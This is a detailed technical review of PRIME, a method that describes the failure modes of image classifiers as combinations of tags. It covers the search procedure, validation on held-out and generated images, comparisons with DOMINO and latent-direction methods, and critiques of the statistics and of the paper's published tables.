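# The PRIME method for describing where image classifiers fail

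## What PRIME is and how it works

PRIME (Prioritizing Interpretability in Failure Mode Extraction) is a method for finding groups of images that a trained image classifier often gets wrong and describing each group in ordinary words. Rezaei, Saberi and two colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced it in *PRIME* (2023), which ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published in 2024. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "fox" or "bear". People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures it puts in the right class.

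A failure mode is a group of images that share describable features and on which a classifier is much less accurate than on the rest of their class. Other papers call these groups slices or error slices. One classifier in the paper sorts photographs from Living17, a collection covering 17 broad animal classes. It correctly classifies 81.96% of the foxes, but only 47.83% of those in dry grass and 35.29% of those in a zoo with something white in the picture.

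Failure modes can arise when the training data has few examples of a group, wrong labels for it, or a spurious correlation, which is a feature that often appears with a class but doesn't define it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes how some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss patients who don't have a drain yet, and a missed case could be fatal.

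Anyone with labelled images can easily find a classifier's individual errors by comparing its output with the labels. Working out what the errors have in common is harder. A person can look through the misclassified images, but that is slow and hard to repeat for every new model, so researchers have tried to automate this search for patterns.

### Two earlier methods

Rezaei and colleagues compare PRIME with two automatic methods, both of which depend on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) in one shared latent space. Images and texts with similar content are meant to be close together in this space, so a picture of a dog on a beach should be close to the sentence "a dog on a beach".

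DOMINO, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, computes CLIP embeddings for all the images and then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own region of latent space and its own mix of true and predicted classes. Images end up together when their embeddings are close and the classifier makes the same kind of mistake on them. An adjustable weight sets how much the mistakes count. To describe a cluster, DOMINO averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, which leaves roughly what is distinctive about the cluster. It then picks the best-matching phrase from a large set of candidates. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak groups, and DOMINO identified 36% of those groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

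In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) look for a direction instead of clusters. For each class, they train a second, simple classifier (a linear support vector machine) to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original classifier got that image right. This second classifier draws a flat boundary between the successes and the mistakes, and the failure direction is perpendicular to that boundary. To caption it, they take the embeddings of candidates such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", subtract the embedding of the generic "a photo of a person", and keep the candidate whose result aligns best with the failure direction. They tested this on a face dataset in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images the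 method flagged as likely errors. Because each class has one boundary, the method finds only one direction per class, and Jain and colleagues leave separating several failure modes within a class to future work.

Both methods first find a cluster or a direction and then look for a phrase that describes it, but there may be no short phrase that fits. Rezaei and colleagues doubt that distance in latent space tracks shared meaning well enough, so PRIME first describes every image in words and then checks which combinations of words go with low accuracy. Because these combinations define the groups PRIME reports, every group has a description from the start.

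### Tagging the images

The words come from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a tagging model that lists the objects and attributes it detects in an image. For a photograph of a fox, the tags might include "orange", "grass", "trees", "walking" and "zoo". Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained RAM on up to 14 million captioned images, mostly from the web (*Recognize Anything*, 2023). A program extracted tags from the captions, and further steps filled in missing tags and removed doubtful ones. The vocabulary has 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions, or 4,585 once synonyms are merged.

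PRIME runs RAM on every image and pools the tags separately for each class, because the same tag can help classification in one class and hurt it in another. For example, in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, water in the picture makes a waterbird easier to classify and a landbird harder.

PRIME then drops the rare tags. The cut-off was 50, 100 or 200 images in the paper's experiments, depending on the size of the dataset. About 100 tags per class usually remain.

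### The search

For each class, PRIME goes through every combination of up to four tags and measures the classifier's accuracy on the images of that class that carry all the tags in the combination. It searches one set of images, called the discovery images, and the results are checked on a separate set, called the held-out images.

Some notation helps here. Write S for a set of tags, A(S) for the accuracy on images of class c that carry every tag in S, and A(c) for the accuracy on the whole class. PRIME reports S as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

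1. At least s images of class c carry all the tags in S.
2. A(S) ≤ A(c) − a, so the group is at least a percentage points less accurate than the class.
3. For every tag t in S, A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b_n, where n is the number of tags in S. The usual values are b_2 = 10, b_3 = 5 and b_4 = 2.5 percentage points.

The third condition makes S a minimal tag set. Removing any one tag gives a larger group of images, which must be clearly easier for the classifier. If the classifier scores 40% both on foxes in snow and on foxes in snow with a tree in view, then "tree" adds nothing, and PRIME rejects the pair "snow" and "tree". A single tag needs no such test because removing it leaves the whole class, which the second condition already covers.

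Each parameter involves a trade-off:

- A higher a gives harder failure modes, but fewer of them.
- A higher s gives groups that are more likely to hold up on new images, at the price of missing small ones. Large datasets can afford a higher s. The authors used 30 for Living17 and 100 in their listed results for several other datasets.
- The maximum number of tags, l, limits how detailed a description can get. The authors set it to 4 because combinations of more than five tags left too few images in their datasets.
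- Higher values of b_n remove more of the redundant tags, but they also reject combinations in which one tag matters only a little. The authors call their values a sample choice and leave users free to change them.

The values for s and b_n are slightly mismatched. In a group of 30 images, one image accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, which is more than the 2.5 points that the fourth tag of a four-tag set has to contribute. A single image can therefore decide whether a set passes when the group is near the minimum size.

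A combination of tags can also score badly by chance. Suppose the classifier gets 86.23% of a class right and someone draws 30 images from it at random. The chance that the draw scores 30 points below the class is about 1 in 70,000, but 100 tags allow about 4.1 million combinations of up to four. Most of these have too few images to count, and many overlap, so there should be far fewer false alarms than multiplying the two numbers suggests. Some could still get through, which is a good reason for the separate check on held-out images.

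The search takes O(|T|^l |D|) time in the worst case, where |T| is the number of tags for a class and |D| is the number of images. At l = 4, doubling the number of tags multiplies the worst-case time by 16. In practice the search is quick, partly because the program skips combinations of tags that few images have. Adding a tag can't make a group larger, so if a pair of tags has too few images, every larger set containing that pair does too. With l = 4, s = 30 and a = 30 points, the search covered the 88,400 images of Living17 in under five minutes.

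That run found 132 failure modes: 36 with one tag, 68 with two, 24 with three and 4 with four.

There are fewer than 132 separate problems because some of the reported groups overlap. The third condition compares a set with its own subsets, but PRIME can still report both. For wolves, the paper lists "den" at 49.06%, "den" with "hide" at 22.22% and "den" with "lay" at 29.27%, and these groups overlap. Near-synonyms also cause repeats. In the class "cat", the pairs "tiger" with "walk" and "bengal tiger" with "walk" both score 28.57%, and they may well describe the same photographs.

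The published list also contains entries that do not fit the stated settings. For the class "cat", which has an accuracy of 89.58%, the list includes "hide" with "stand" at 82.50%, a drop of 7 points in a run that required 30. The accuracies may have been measured on different images from the ones PRIME searched, but the paper does not explain the mismatch.

Rezaei and colleagues also wrote a greedy version of the search for larger problems, though they did not need it for their own experiments. At each stage, this version keeps only the tags that lower accuracy the most and builds larger combinations from them. It is faster but misses some failure modes, most likely those whose tags do little harm separately.

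The paper's abstract refers to the presence or absence of tags, but in both versions the search as defined only looks at tags that are present. In the X-ray example, the dangerous group is the patients without a chest drain, and no set of present tags means "no drain". PRIME could find that group only indirectly, through some other tag that tends to appear on those images.

### The ape example

The paper's main worked example is the class "ape" in Living17, with the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". On the discovery images, the classifier gets 86.23% of all ape images right, but only 41.88% of those with all three tags. The drop is 44.35 points, more than the 30 that the second condition requires.

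To check the third condition one needs the accuracies for the smaller tag sets, and the paper gives those for held-out images:

| Tags | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| black | 73.21% |

Removing "black" from the triple raises accuracy by 15.15 points, removing "branch" by 15.07, and removing "hang" by 13.49. The condition requires 5 points, so all three tags are necessary on these images too. Accuracy on the full triple is also nearly the same as in the original search.

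The pairs show how sharp the cut-offs are. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for the whole class, so this calculation uses the 86.23% from the discovery images instead. A group must then score 56.23% or less to count as a failure mode. "Branch" with "black" meets this cut-off, and the paper treats it as a failure mode elsewhere. "Hang" with "black" misses by 0.02 points and "hang" with "branch" by 0.10, although all three pairs are about equally hard. An auditor should probably also look at the near misses, or run the search with several values of a.

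The single tags score only 13 to 17 points below the class figure, so a search that tried one tag at a time with the same cut-off would find nothing here. This is the best argument for searching combinations of tags.

The search finds tags that go together with errors, but it does not show why the pictures in this example are hard. The classifier might be reacting to something else they share, such as poor light under trees.

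### Errors and ambiguity in the tags

PRIME cannot detect a failure mode if RAM has no tag for the feature involved or often misses it. Zhang and colleagues report that RAM has trouble with counting and with fine distinctions, such as car models or species of birds and flowers. PRIME is therefore unlikely to return "three foxes" as a failure mode, even if the classifier often misclassifies groups of foxes.

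Precision and recall measure how reliable a tagger is. Precision is the share of its tags that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct tags that it assigns. Zhang and colleagues measured both for RAM on several public datasets. For common categories in OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs, RAM reached 80.3% precision and 75.7% recall. On ADE20k, a set of scenes with many small objects, it reached 53.2% precision and 50.0% recall.

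Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM's tags against human judgement on Living17, using 100 random butterfly images and the 55 tags left for that class after filtering. Average precision was 86.85% and average recall was 81.85%. These are good figures for single tags, but the check covered only one of the 17 classes, and most of the failure modes found on Living17 combine two or more tags.

Errors become more common when tags are combined. Suppose RAM's mistakes on different tags were independent and the butterfly figures held for every tag. Then all three tags would be correct on about 66% of the images in a three-tag group (0.8685 cubed), and the group would contain about 55% of the images that belong in it (0.8185 cubed). Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If RAM tends to get several tags right on clear pictures and several wrong on murky ones, the true figures would be higher.

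Such tagging errors can make PRIME miss failures in two ways. Missing images make groups smaller, so some real failure modes fall below the minimum size. Wrongly included images will often be easier to classify, which pulls the group's accuracy back towards the class average and hides part of the problem. Tagging errors can also mislabel a failure. If blurred or crowded pictures cause errors in both RAM and the classifier, a wrong tag may group hard images under a misleading name.

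Some images in the class "cat" are tagged "tiger". RAM may be mistagging striped cats, or real tigers may be mislabelled as cats in the dataset. It is impossible to tell which from the tags alone, so one would want to look at the photographs.

The authors expect PRIME to improve as taggers do. General taggers are a poor fit for specialised material such as medical images, but the authors expect someone to train suitable ones.

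A correct tag can still be ambiguous, especially if it is an adjective. RAM tags an image "white" without recording what is white. In the zoo example, it could be the fox or a wall, so that failure mode describes fox pictures with a zoo and something white, not necessarily white foxes in a zoo.

PRIME's output is therefore a bag of words, meaning the class name and the tags with no grammar to connect them. When Rezaei and colleagues score their descriptions automatically, they use strings like "a photo of ape black branch". A language model could turn that into a sentence, but it would probably write "a black ape on a branch", and the tags do not establish that the ape is what is black. Rezaei and colleagues use a language model only to write prompts for an image generator in one of their tests. However, their introduction describes the main example as a black ape hanging from a tree branch,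 which assumes relations that the tags do not establish.

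## Tests on new photographs and generated images

PRIME selects groups because the classifier scores badly on them, so confirming that they are hard requires images that weren't used to find them. Some groups look harder than they are because of chance, and a search for low scores is more likely to pick them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from an audit of a language model. A search through 34 properties of benchmark questions found one associated with a 36-point difference in the model's error rate, but the difference was 5 points on questions kept out of the search.

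PRIME's search is far wider, with roughly 4.1 million possible combinations per class. If each combination were a separate draw of 30 images with a 1 in 70,000 chance of falling 30 points short by accident, there would be about 58 false findings per class, or nearly 1,000 across the 17 classes of Living17. The search returned only 132 findings in total, but that total doesn't show how many are due to chance.

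### Accuracy on held-out photographs

Rezaei and colleagues checked a failure mode by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the held-out images of the same class that have all its tags. On Living17, with a minimum group size of 30 and a minimum drop of 30 points, about 86% of the failure modes still had a drop of at least 25 points on the held-out images. They ran the same test on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that their classifier sorts into young and old. With a minimum group size of 50, about 79% of the failure modes there had a drop of at least 20 points.

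Chance can't explain most of these drops in accuracy. If a group of images was hard only by chance, the classifier should be about as accurate on new images of that kind as on the rest of the class. At the ape class's accuracy of 86.23%, a random group of 30 new images would score at least 25 points below the class about once in 2,800 tries, and a group of 10 would do so about 4% of the time. The 14% of Living17 failure modes with a gap of less than 25 points could be due to chance, or could be real weaknesses that are milder than they first looked.

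Rezaei and colleagues also report how closely the drops on the two sets of images correlate. The table includes Entity13, which has 13 broad classes such as wheeled vehicles and accessories.

| Dataset | Minimum group size (s) | Minimum drop (a) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 25 | 25 | 0.70 |
| Living17 | 30 | 30 | 0.72 |
| Living17 | 50 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Entity13 | 100 | 30 | 0.73 |
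| Entity13 | 200 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Entity13 | 200 | 25 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| CelebA | 100 | 30 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 100 | 25 | 0.81 |

The groups that look worst in the search therefore tend to be the worst on new images too. However, a correlation doesn't measure whether the drops get smaller on new images, because it would be perfect even if every drop halved.

The authors conclude that stricter values of s and a give failure modes that generalize better. There is good reason to expect this of s, because in a group of 100 images instead of 30, a 30-point shortfall would arise by chance less than once in a billion draws. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), whose later method *HiBug2* also tags images before grouping them, likewise expect results on larger groups to generalize better. The correlations support this only on CelebA, where raising s from 50 to 100 increases the correlation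 from 0.60 to 0.83. On the other two datasets, a larger s makes almost no difference. Raising a from 25 to 30 lowers the correlation on Entity13, but this is weak evidence against a stricter a, because a higher threshold leaves only groups with large drops, and correlations usually fall when the range of values narrows.

The paper calls the two quantities "train drop" and "test drop", which suggests that the discovery images were also the classifier's training images. If so, the search would miss any group that the classifier gets right only because it trained on those images.

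Rezaei and colleagues don't test each failure mode for statistical significance, though other searches of this kind do. *SubROC* (2025) describes a search for subgroups on which a two-class classifier does unusually well or badly. The search compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of held-out data that have the same size and class balance, then corrects the results to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) introduces a method with guaranteed control of this rate for searches through a model's behaviours.

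A held-out check alone does not filter out every chance pattern. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled a model's errors at random, so that no real pattern remained, the first stage of their procedure still selected something in 23.0% of simulated audits on one benchmark. The held-out check reduced this to 8.5%. Someone using PRIME could add a significance test with little extra work, because the held-out images already have tags.

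### The published lists

Rezaei and colleagues report 59 different failure modes from eight classes in four datasets, all from runs with a stated minimum accuracy drop of 30 points. In 24 of them, including the cat group "hide" with "stand" and all 11 entries for Waterbirds, the reported accuracy is less than 30 points below the accuracy for the whole class. The classifier gets only 33% of waterbirds right, so a failure mode in that class would need an accuracy of 3% or less to meet the threshold, and the lowest reported figure is 6.67%.

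Some entries also break the rule against redundant tags. For example, "shopping cart" scores 53.03% and "sit" with "shopping cart" scores 43.90%, a difference of 9.13 points instead of the required 10.

The printed figures are probably held-out accuracies, and two calculations point that way.

The Waterbirds run required at least 100 discovery images in a group, but all 11 printed percentages match fractions with denominators below 100. For example, 64.58% is 31/48 and 69.86% is 51/73. Some groups of 100 or more images would give such percentages by coincidence, but all 11 are unlikely to. Computing the percentages on smaller groups of held-out images would explain the pattern.

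Of the 26 Living17 entries printed for wolves and cats, 22 (85%) have a drop of at least 25 points, close to the 86% that Rezaei and colleagues report for held-out images.

If this reading is right, the drop for the failure mode "hide" with "stand" shrank from at least 30 points to 7 on new photographs. An auditor would want both figures for every entry, but the lists give only one.

Entries can overlap heavily. Eight of the 13 wolf entries contain "den" or "hide", and a single weakness, such as trouble with partly hidden wolves, could produce all eight. Repantis and colleagues had the same problem in a test with a known cause of errors. Five of their six confirmed patterns involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups, and they treated the five as one pattern. Overlap also affects the 86% figure, because one persistent weakness can make many entries pass the held-out check.

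The cat entries may have a different common cause. Five of the 13 contain "tiger" or "bengal tiger", and three more are "zoo", "enclosure" and "habitat". Living17 comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry's *BREEDS* (2020), which introduced Living17, includes ImageNet's "tiger cat" in the domestic cat class. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes a sample of 50 "tiger cat" images that split into two clusters, one of them made up of real tigers with the wrong label. Up to eight of the 13 cat entries may therefore come from pictures of tigers labelled as cats, where the classifier is marked wrong for not matching the incorrect label.

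Testing on held-out photographs can't reveal this, because they have the same labelling errors, but a person who looks at the pictures would probably notice it.

Tagging errors can also make a group's failures look systematic when they aren't. The method in *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore tests whether errors become more common as images match a description more closely. PRIME treats each tag as either present or absent, so it can't test for this trend.

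### The comparison with DOMINO

Rezaei and colleagues also found that DOMINO's failure modes generalized less well to held-out images than PRIME's did. They left out the method of Jain and colleagues, which reports only about ten images per class.

The test selected images differently for the two methods. For PRIME, the tagger that had defined the groups also selected the new images. For DOMINO, the same vision-language model that DOMINO uses retrieved the held-out images that best matched each cluster's caption. A poor caption would retrieve the wrong images even if the cluster reflected a real weakness in the classifier.

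DOMINO doesn't need captions to sort new images, because its fitted mixture model can assign them to clusters directly. Eyuboglu and colleagues evaluated it that way, fitting the clusters on one set of images and applying them to another. DOMINO's weaker result is therefore evidence against its captions, and its clusters may still carry over to new images. PRIME does have an advantage for someone who has only the description.

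### One, two and three tags

Bias-to-Text, a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues, looks for single concepts associated with errors. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this misses the hardest groups of images, as in the ape example. For failure modes with three tags, they measured the average drop in accuracy on held-out images for all three tags, for pairs of them and for single tags.

| Dataset | One tag | Two tags | Three tags |
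|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 8.18 | 17.13 | 26.82 |
| Entity13 | 14.86 | 25.29 | 34.75 |
| CelebA | 9.02 | 16.84 | 23.25 |
| Waterbirds | 7.19 | 14.43 | 23.35 |

PRIME accepts only minimal tag sets, so full sets must be harder than their pairs on the discovery images, and comparing accuracies there would not show that the extra tags matter. Held-out images don't have to follow the same order. On those images, accuracy is still lower with three tags than with two, by 6.4 points on CelebA and by 8.9 to 9.7 points on the other datasets, so the extra tags do pick out harder pictures.

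On three of the four datasets, the average drop for three-tag groups is less than 30 points on new images, although the printed runs required a drop of at least 30 points on the discovery images. PRIME's search therefore probably overestimates the drop in most cases. These averages are based on few failure modes, however. The printed runs found 24 with three tags on Living17 and only 9 on Waterbirds.

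With the same thresholds, a search for single tags would miss 96 of the 132 failure modes on Living17, 63 of 108 on Entity13, 38 of 83 on CelebA and 17 of 21 on Waterbirds. The loss of information is smaller than these counts suggest, because many of the missed combinations include a tag that is already a failure mode by itself. For example, an auditor who knew about "den" would already have most of the information in "den" with "hide".

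### Generated images

The last test uses new pictures made from the descriptions. If a description captures what makes a group hard to classify, pictures made from it should be hard to classify too.

Rezaei and colleagues used 15 of the 17 classes in Living17, leaving out butterflies and dogs because the classifier was almost always right on them. For each class, they chose two failure modes with no images in common and two "success modes", which are sets of tags on which the classifier had 100% accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 turned each set of tags into a caption, and a diffusion model generated 50 pictures per caption, for a total of 3,000. The researchers had fine-tuned the diffusion model on Living17 so that its pictures would resemble the classifier's training data.

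The classifier did worse on the failure-mode pictures than on the success-mode pictures in all three classes that the paper illustrates (bears, parrots and foxes). The paper presents this accuracy gap as further support for PRIME. One advantage of this test over the one on held-out photographs is that RAM doesn't select the pictures, so its tagging errors can't carry over directly from the search.

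Using success modes as the comparison makes the gap look large. Some of the hardest groups are compared with groups that had no errors, so a gap could appear even if the failure-mode pictures were no harder than an average picture of the class. Pictures generated from a plain caption such as "a photo of an ape" would have been a better baseline.

The captions also add meaning that the tags don't have. ChatGPT turned "black" and "branch" into "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch", and the single tag "sky" into "a photo of an ape in the sky". In the original photographs, "sky" presumably meant that some sky was visible, so a picture of an ape in the sky could confuse a classifier for different reasons.

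Image generators also don't reliably draw what a caption asks for. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, 2025) tested five of them and found that they often get specific attributes wrong, such as the number and colour of objects. These mistakes could bias the result in either direction. If the generator leaves out the branch, the picture may be easier to classify than real images from the failure mode. If it draws a deformed ape, the picture may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to branches. More detailed captions give the generator more chances to make mistakes. Running RAM on the generated pictures would show how many contain the intended tags, but Rezaei and colleagues don't report doing this.

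Accuracy on generated pictures can also differ greatly from accuracy on photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 79.6% on new pictures from the same generator and 45.5% on real photographs. PRIME does the reverse, testing a classifier trained on photographs on generated pictures, and fine-tuning the generator should narrow the difference. Comparing two sets of pictures from one generator also removes some of the problem. Even so, the accuracy gap between the two sets is a poor guide to how often the classifier would fail on real photographs of the same scenes, and the held-out results are a better one.

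## Tests of the descriptions and of the case against clustering

The held-out results show that most of PRIME's groups are hard for the classifier, but not how well the descriptions fit the images. People would normally judge the fit by looking. Rezaei and colleagues considered this impractical for a large study, so they used CLIP to grade the descriptions. They adapted the idea from CLIPScore, an earlier automatic measure for image captions.

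### The three scores

The similarity of an image x and a description t, written sim(x, t), is the dot product of their CLIP embeddings, each scaled to length 1. A better match gives a higher value. The paper uses it to compute three scores:

- Similarity is the mean of sim(x, t) over the images in a group. Higher is better.
- Coherency is the standard deviation of the same values. Lower is better, because the description should fit all the images about equally well.
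- Specificity is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a random image from the group matches the description better than a random image of the same class from outside the group. A score of 0.5 is chance.

The first two measures can be misleading without the third. "A photo of a fox" would match any group of foxes well and fairly evenly, but its AUROC would be near 0.5 because it fits all the other foxes too. A caption unrelated to the pictures could also get a low standard deviation by matching them all equally badly.

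### PRIME against DOMINO

Rezaei and colleagues adjusted DOMINO to produce about as many failure modes as PRIME. They report that PRIME did better on all three scores across various datasets, but the paper's text does not give the size of the differences.

Some of DOMINO's captions for Living17 are very strange. They include "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale" for foxes, "a photo of the bullet wound" for salamanders, and "a photo of the tehsil leader" for cats (a tehsil is a district in South Asia). Other captions make sense. Foxes also get "the desert", "the arctic" and "a coyote", which could describe where some foxes live or what they look like. Cats get "the zoological garden", which agrees with PRIME's result that the classifier gets only 50% of the cats tagged "zoo" right. An auditor would have to look at the pictures to know which captions to trust.

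Eyuboglu and colleagues had already tested how well DOMINO names known weak groups by having it rank thousands of candidate phrases for each one. The group's name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the group was hard to classify, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. When another phrase ranked first, it may still have been related to the group.

Some of PRIME's advantage on the three scores comes from how it forms its groups. If PRIME reports a group of foxes with the tag "grass", RAM has already assigned "grass" to every image in that group. The AUROC then mostly measures whether CLIP agrees with RAM about which fox images show grass. DOMINO forms its groups without phrases and then has to find a phrase for each one. PRIME's descriptions may well be better for the reader, but better descriptions don't show that its groups capture the classifier's weaknesses better.

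None of the three scores uses the classifier's accuracy. Grouping the foxes by randomly chosen tags would probably give scores similar to PRIME's, even if the classifier was right about every fox. The scores are only useful alongside a separate check that the groups are hard for the classifier.

Rezaei and colleagues point out that DOMINO chooses its caption to maximise similarity in latent space, which should help it on a test based on similarity. However, DOMINO subtracts the class average first, so its caption doesn't need to mention foxes. PRIME's descriptions always include the class name, which should raise their similarity to every image in the group. This gives PRIME an unfair advantage on the first score, which adding "fox" to DOMINO's captions would easily have fixed. The advantage should matter much less for the AUROC, where all the images are from the same class.

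The two methods also choose from different words. PRIME uses only tags that RAM found in the images, while DOMINO's candidates evidently included phrases with no connection to animals. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a later method, gives that method and DOMINO the same concepts when comparing them. For DOMINO, it puts each concept into a sentence, such as "An image of a red digit". Giving DOMINO RAM's tags in a similar way would show how much of PRIME's lead comes from its vocabulary.

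### The comparison with failure directions

Rezaei and colleagues compared PRIME with the method of Jain and colleagues on only two datasets, Living17 and CelebA, because Jain's method needs people to collect suitable words for each dataset. Jain's method scored slightly better than PRIME on CelebA, where it had a detailed, hand-collected vocabulary.

This comparison is biased the other way, against PRIME. The test used only the ten or so most extreme images along each class's failure direction, and the caption is the one that best matches that direction, so CLIP should rate the caption and images as a good match. PRIME's groups on CelebA have at least 50 or 100 images, and groups that large are harder to describe with one phrase.

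Even so, the result shows that a method can search latent space first and still find good descriptions if the candidates are good. Jain and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. They removed many training images of one subclass per class, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals, and gave their method the five subclass names as candidate captions. The method ranked the right name first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% by chance. Choosing from five names is much easier than choosing from thousands of phrases, so the 80% can't be compared directly with DOMINO's 35% to 41%.

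### Coverage and measures of hardness

A method could get excellent description scores while missing most of a classifier's errors. If a classifier makes 100 errors on foxes and a method reports one well-described group containing five of them, the other 95 don't affect the scores. Rezaei and colleagues agree that coverage, the share of errors that fall inside the reported groups, also matters. They didn't compare it because it depends on the dataset and the method's settings. But the number of failure modes depends on those too, and they matched that number between PRIME and DOMINO, so they could have compared coverage in the same way.

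PRIME's three scores and the caption tests for DOMINO and the failure directions had already assessed such descriptions quantitatively. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes too far in saying that no earlier work, PRIME included, had proposed a way to do this. Its own measures do add something to the earlier ones, because they depend on how well the model performs.

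They start with a fixed list of candidate sentences, such as "an image taken at night". A sentence counts as hard if the model's average performance on the images it fits is below the overall average by more than a chosen margin. A method groups the difficult images into clusters and returns a few sentences for each, and Csurka and colleagues measure four things:

| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
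| Average hardness ratio | Share of a cluster's returned sentences that are hard, averaged over clusters |
| Average coverage ratio | Share of a cluster's images that its sentences fit, averaged over clusters |
| True positive rate | Share of all the hard sentences that the method returns |
| Jaccard index | Number of hard sentences returned, divided by the number of sentences that are hard, returned or both |

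The coverage ratio resembles PRIME's similarity score, since both measure how well words fit a group. The true positive rate measures a different kind of coverage from the one above, because it counts hard conditions instead of individual errors.

Their experiments show why fit alone is not enough. They tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained on clear daytime pictures of European cities. The test scenes were harder. Their simplest method, which returns the sentences closest to each cluster, had the best coverage ratios. But on some datasets, most clearly a set of Indian street scenes, few of its sentences described conditions that were hard for the model. On another dataset, several methods returned sentences about fog and rain that fit the pictures, but fog and rain didn't lower the model's performance enough to count as hard.

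PRIME would probably do very well on these measures, partly because its accuracy condition is nearly the same as Csurka and colleagues' definition of a hard sentence and it tries every combination of up to four tags. If RAM were also used to determine which images each tag fits, nearly every description PRIME returned would be hard on the discovery images. A useful test would need held-out images and labels from another source, such as the human annotations that come with some datasets. Csurka and colleagues compared their clustering with DOMINO and one other method, but not with PRIME.

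### Distance and shared tags

Rezaei and colleagues also tested their more general objection to clustering, that distance in latent space doesn't reliably indicate shared content. They used two datasets with detailed labels, so RAM's errors couldn't affect this test.

CelebA has 40 possible tags per image, and CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, has 312. The PRIME paper measures the distance between pairs of images in CLIP's latent space and compares pairs that share many tags with random pairs.

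| Dataset | Shared tags | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Probability of being farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | any number | 9.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | at least 3 | 9.23 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | at least 5 | 8.89 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | at least 7 | 8.32 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
| CUB-200 | any number | 7.37 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| CUB-200 | at least 9 | 7.06 | 1.08 | 0.42 |
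| CUB-200 | at least 15 | 6.29 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| CUB-200 | at least 24 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 0.12 |

Distance clearly tracks shared tags, although the authors emphasise the 0.34. Subtracting the last column from one gives the AUROC for using closeness to tell pairs that share tags from random pairs. This is 0.66 for five shared tags on CelebA, 0.75 for seven, and 0.88 for 24 on CUB-200.

The last row may exaggerate how well distance works. Its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean, which is odd when nearly all random pairs are between 5 and 10 apart. The sampling could have sometimes paired an image with itself. Such pairs could make up much of this row, because an image shares all its tags with itself and few other pairs share 24. If 45% of the pairs had a distance of zero and the rest averaged 6.2 with the usual spread, the mean would be 3.4 and the standard deviation about 3.2, very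 close to the reported figures. For pairs of different images, the probability would then be about 0.22 instead of 0.12.

The row for three shared tags is the most relevant to PRIME, because PRIME's descriptions have at most four tags. At 0.42, these pairs are only slightly closer than random ones, which is the best evidence for the authors' argument. But 0.42 is an average over all kinds of tags. Images that share something conspicuous might be much closer together than images that share a small detail, and the table doesn't separate the two.

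### The nearest-neighbour test

In a second test, Rezaei and colleagues picked a random image, found its N nearest neighbours in latent space and counted the tags that appeared in most of them. For comparison, they looked for the largest set of the original image's tags shared by at least N other images anywhere in the dataset.

On CelebA with N = 50, an average of 4.17 tags appeared in at least 60% of the nearest neighbours, and 2.91 appeared in at least 80%. Choosing images by their tags instead gave an average of 7.55. The gap was larger on CUB-200, where an average of 2.53 tags appeared in at least 70% of the nearest neighbours, compared with 12.34 for images chosen by their tags.

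The second figure has a large advantage because it is a maximum. For each image, the search can choose whichever tags give the best result, while the nearest neighbours come from one fixed measure of distance that doesn't use the tags. If all 50 neighbours shared some number of the image's tags, the search over tags would find at least that many. The nearest neighbours are counted more leniently, however, since a tag only has to appear in 60% of them.

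A better comparison would be with 50 random images. Some tags are so common that they might appear in 60% of any sample, so it's unclear how much of the 4.17 comes from closeness in latent space. The test shows that some sets of shared tags are larger than the ones a neighbourhood gives you, but not that the neighbourhoods are meaningless.

### What follows for clustering

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that if a classifier fails on images with certain tags, a clustering-based method can't find a group made up of only those images. Eyuboglu and colleagues provide independent evidence that clusters are often mixed. They tested DOMINO, a clustering-based method, on ordinary photographs with simulated classifiers whose errors they had concentrated in known groups. Of the ten images that DOMINO ranked highest for the best-matching cluster, an average of 57% belonged to the known group, 23 percentage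 points more than with embeddings from an untrained network. PRIME's groups aren't pure either, because RAM makes tagging mistakes.

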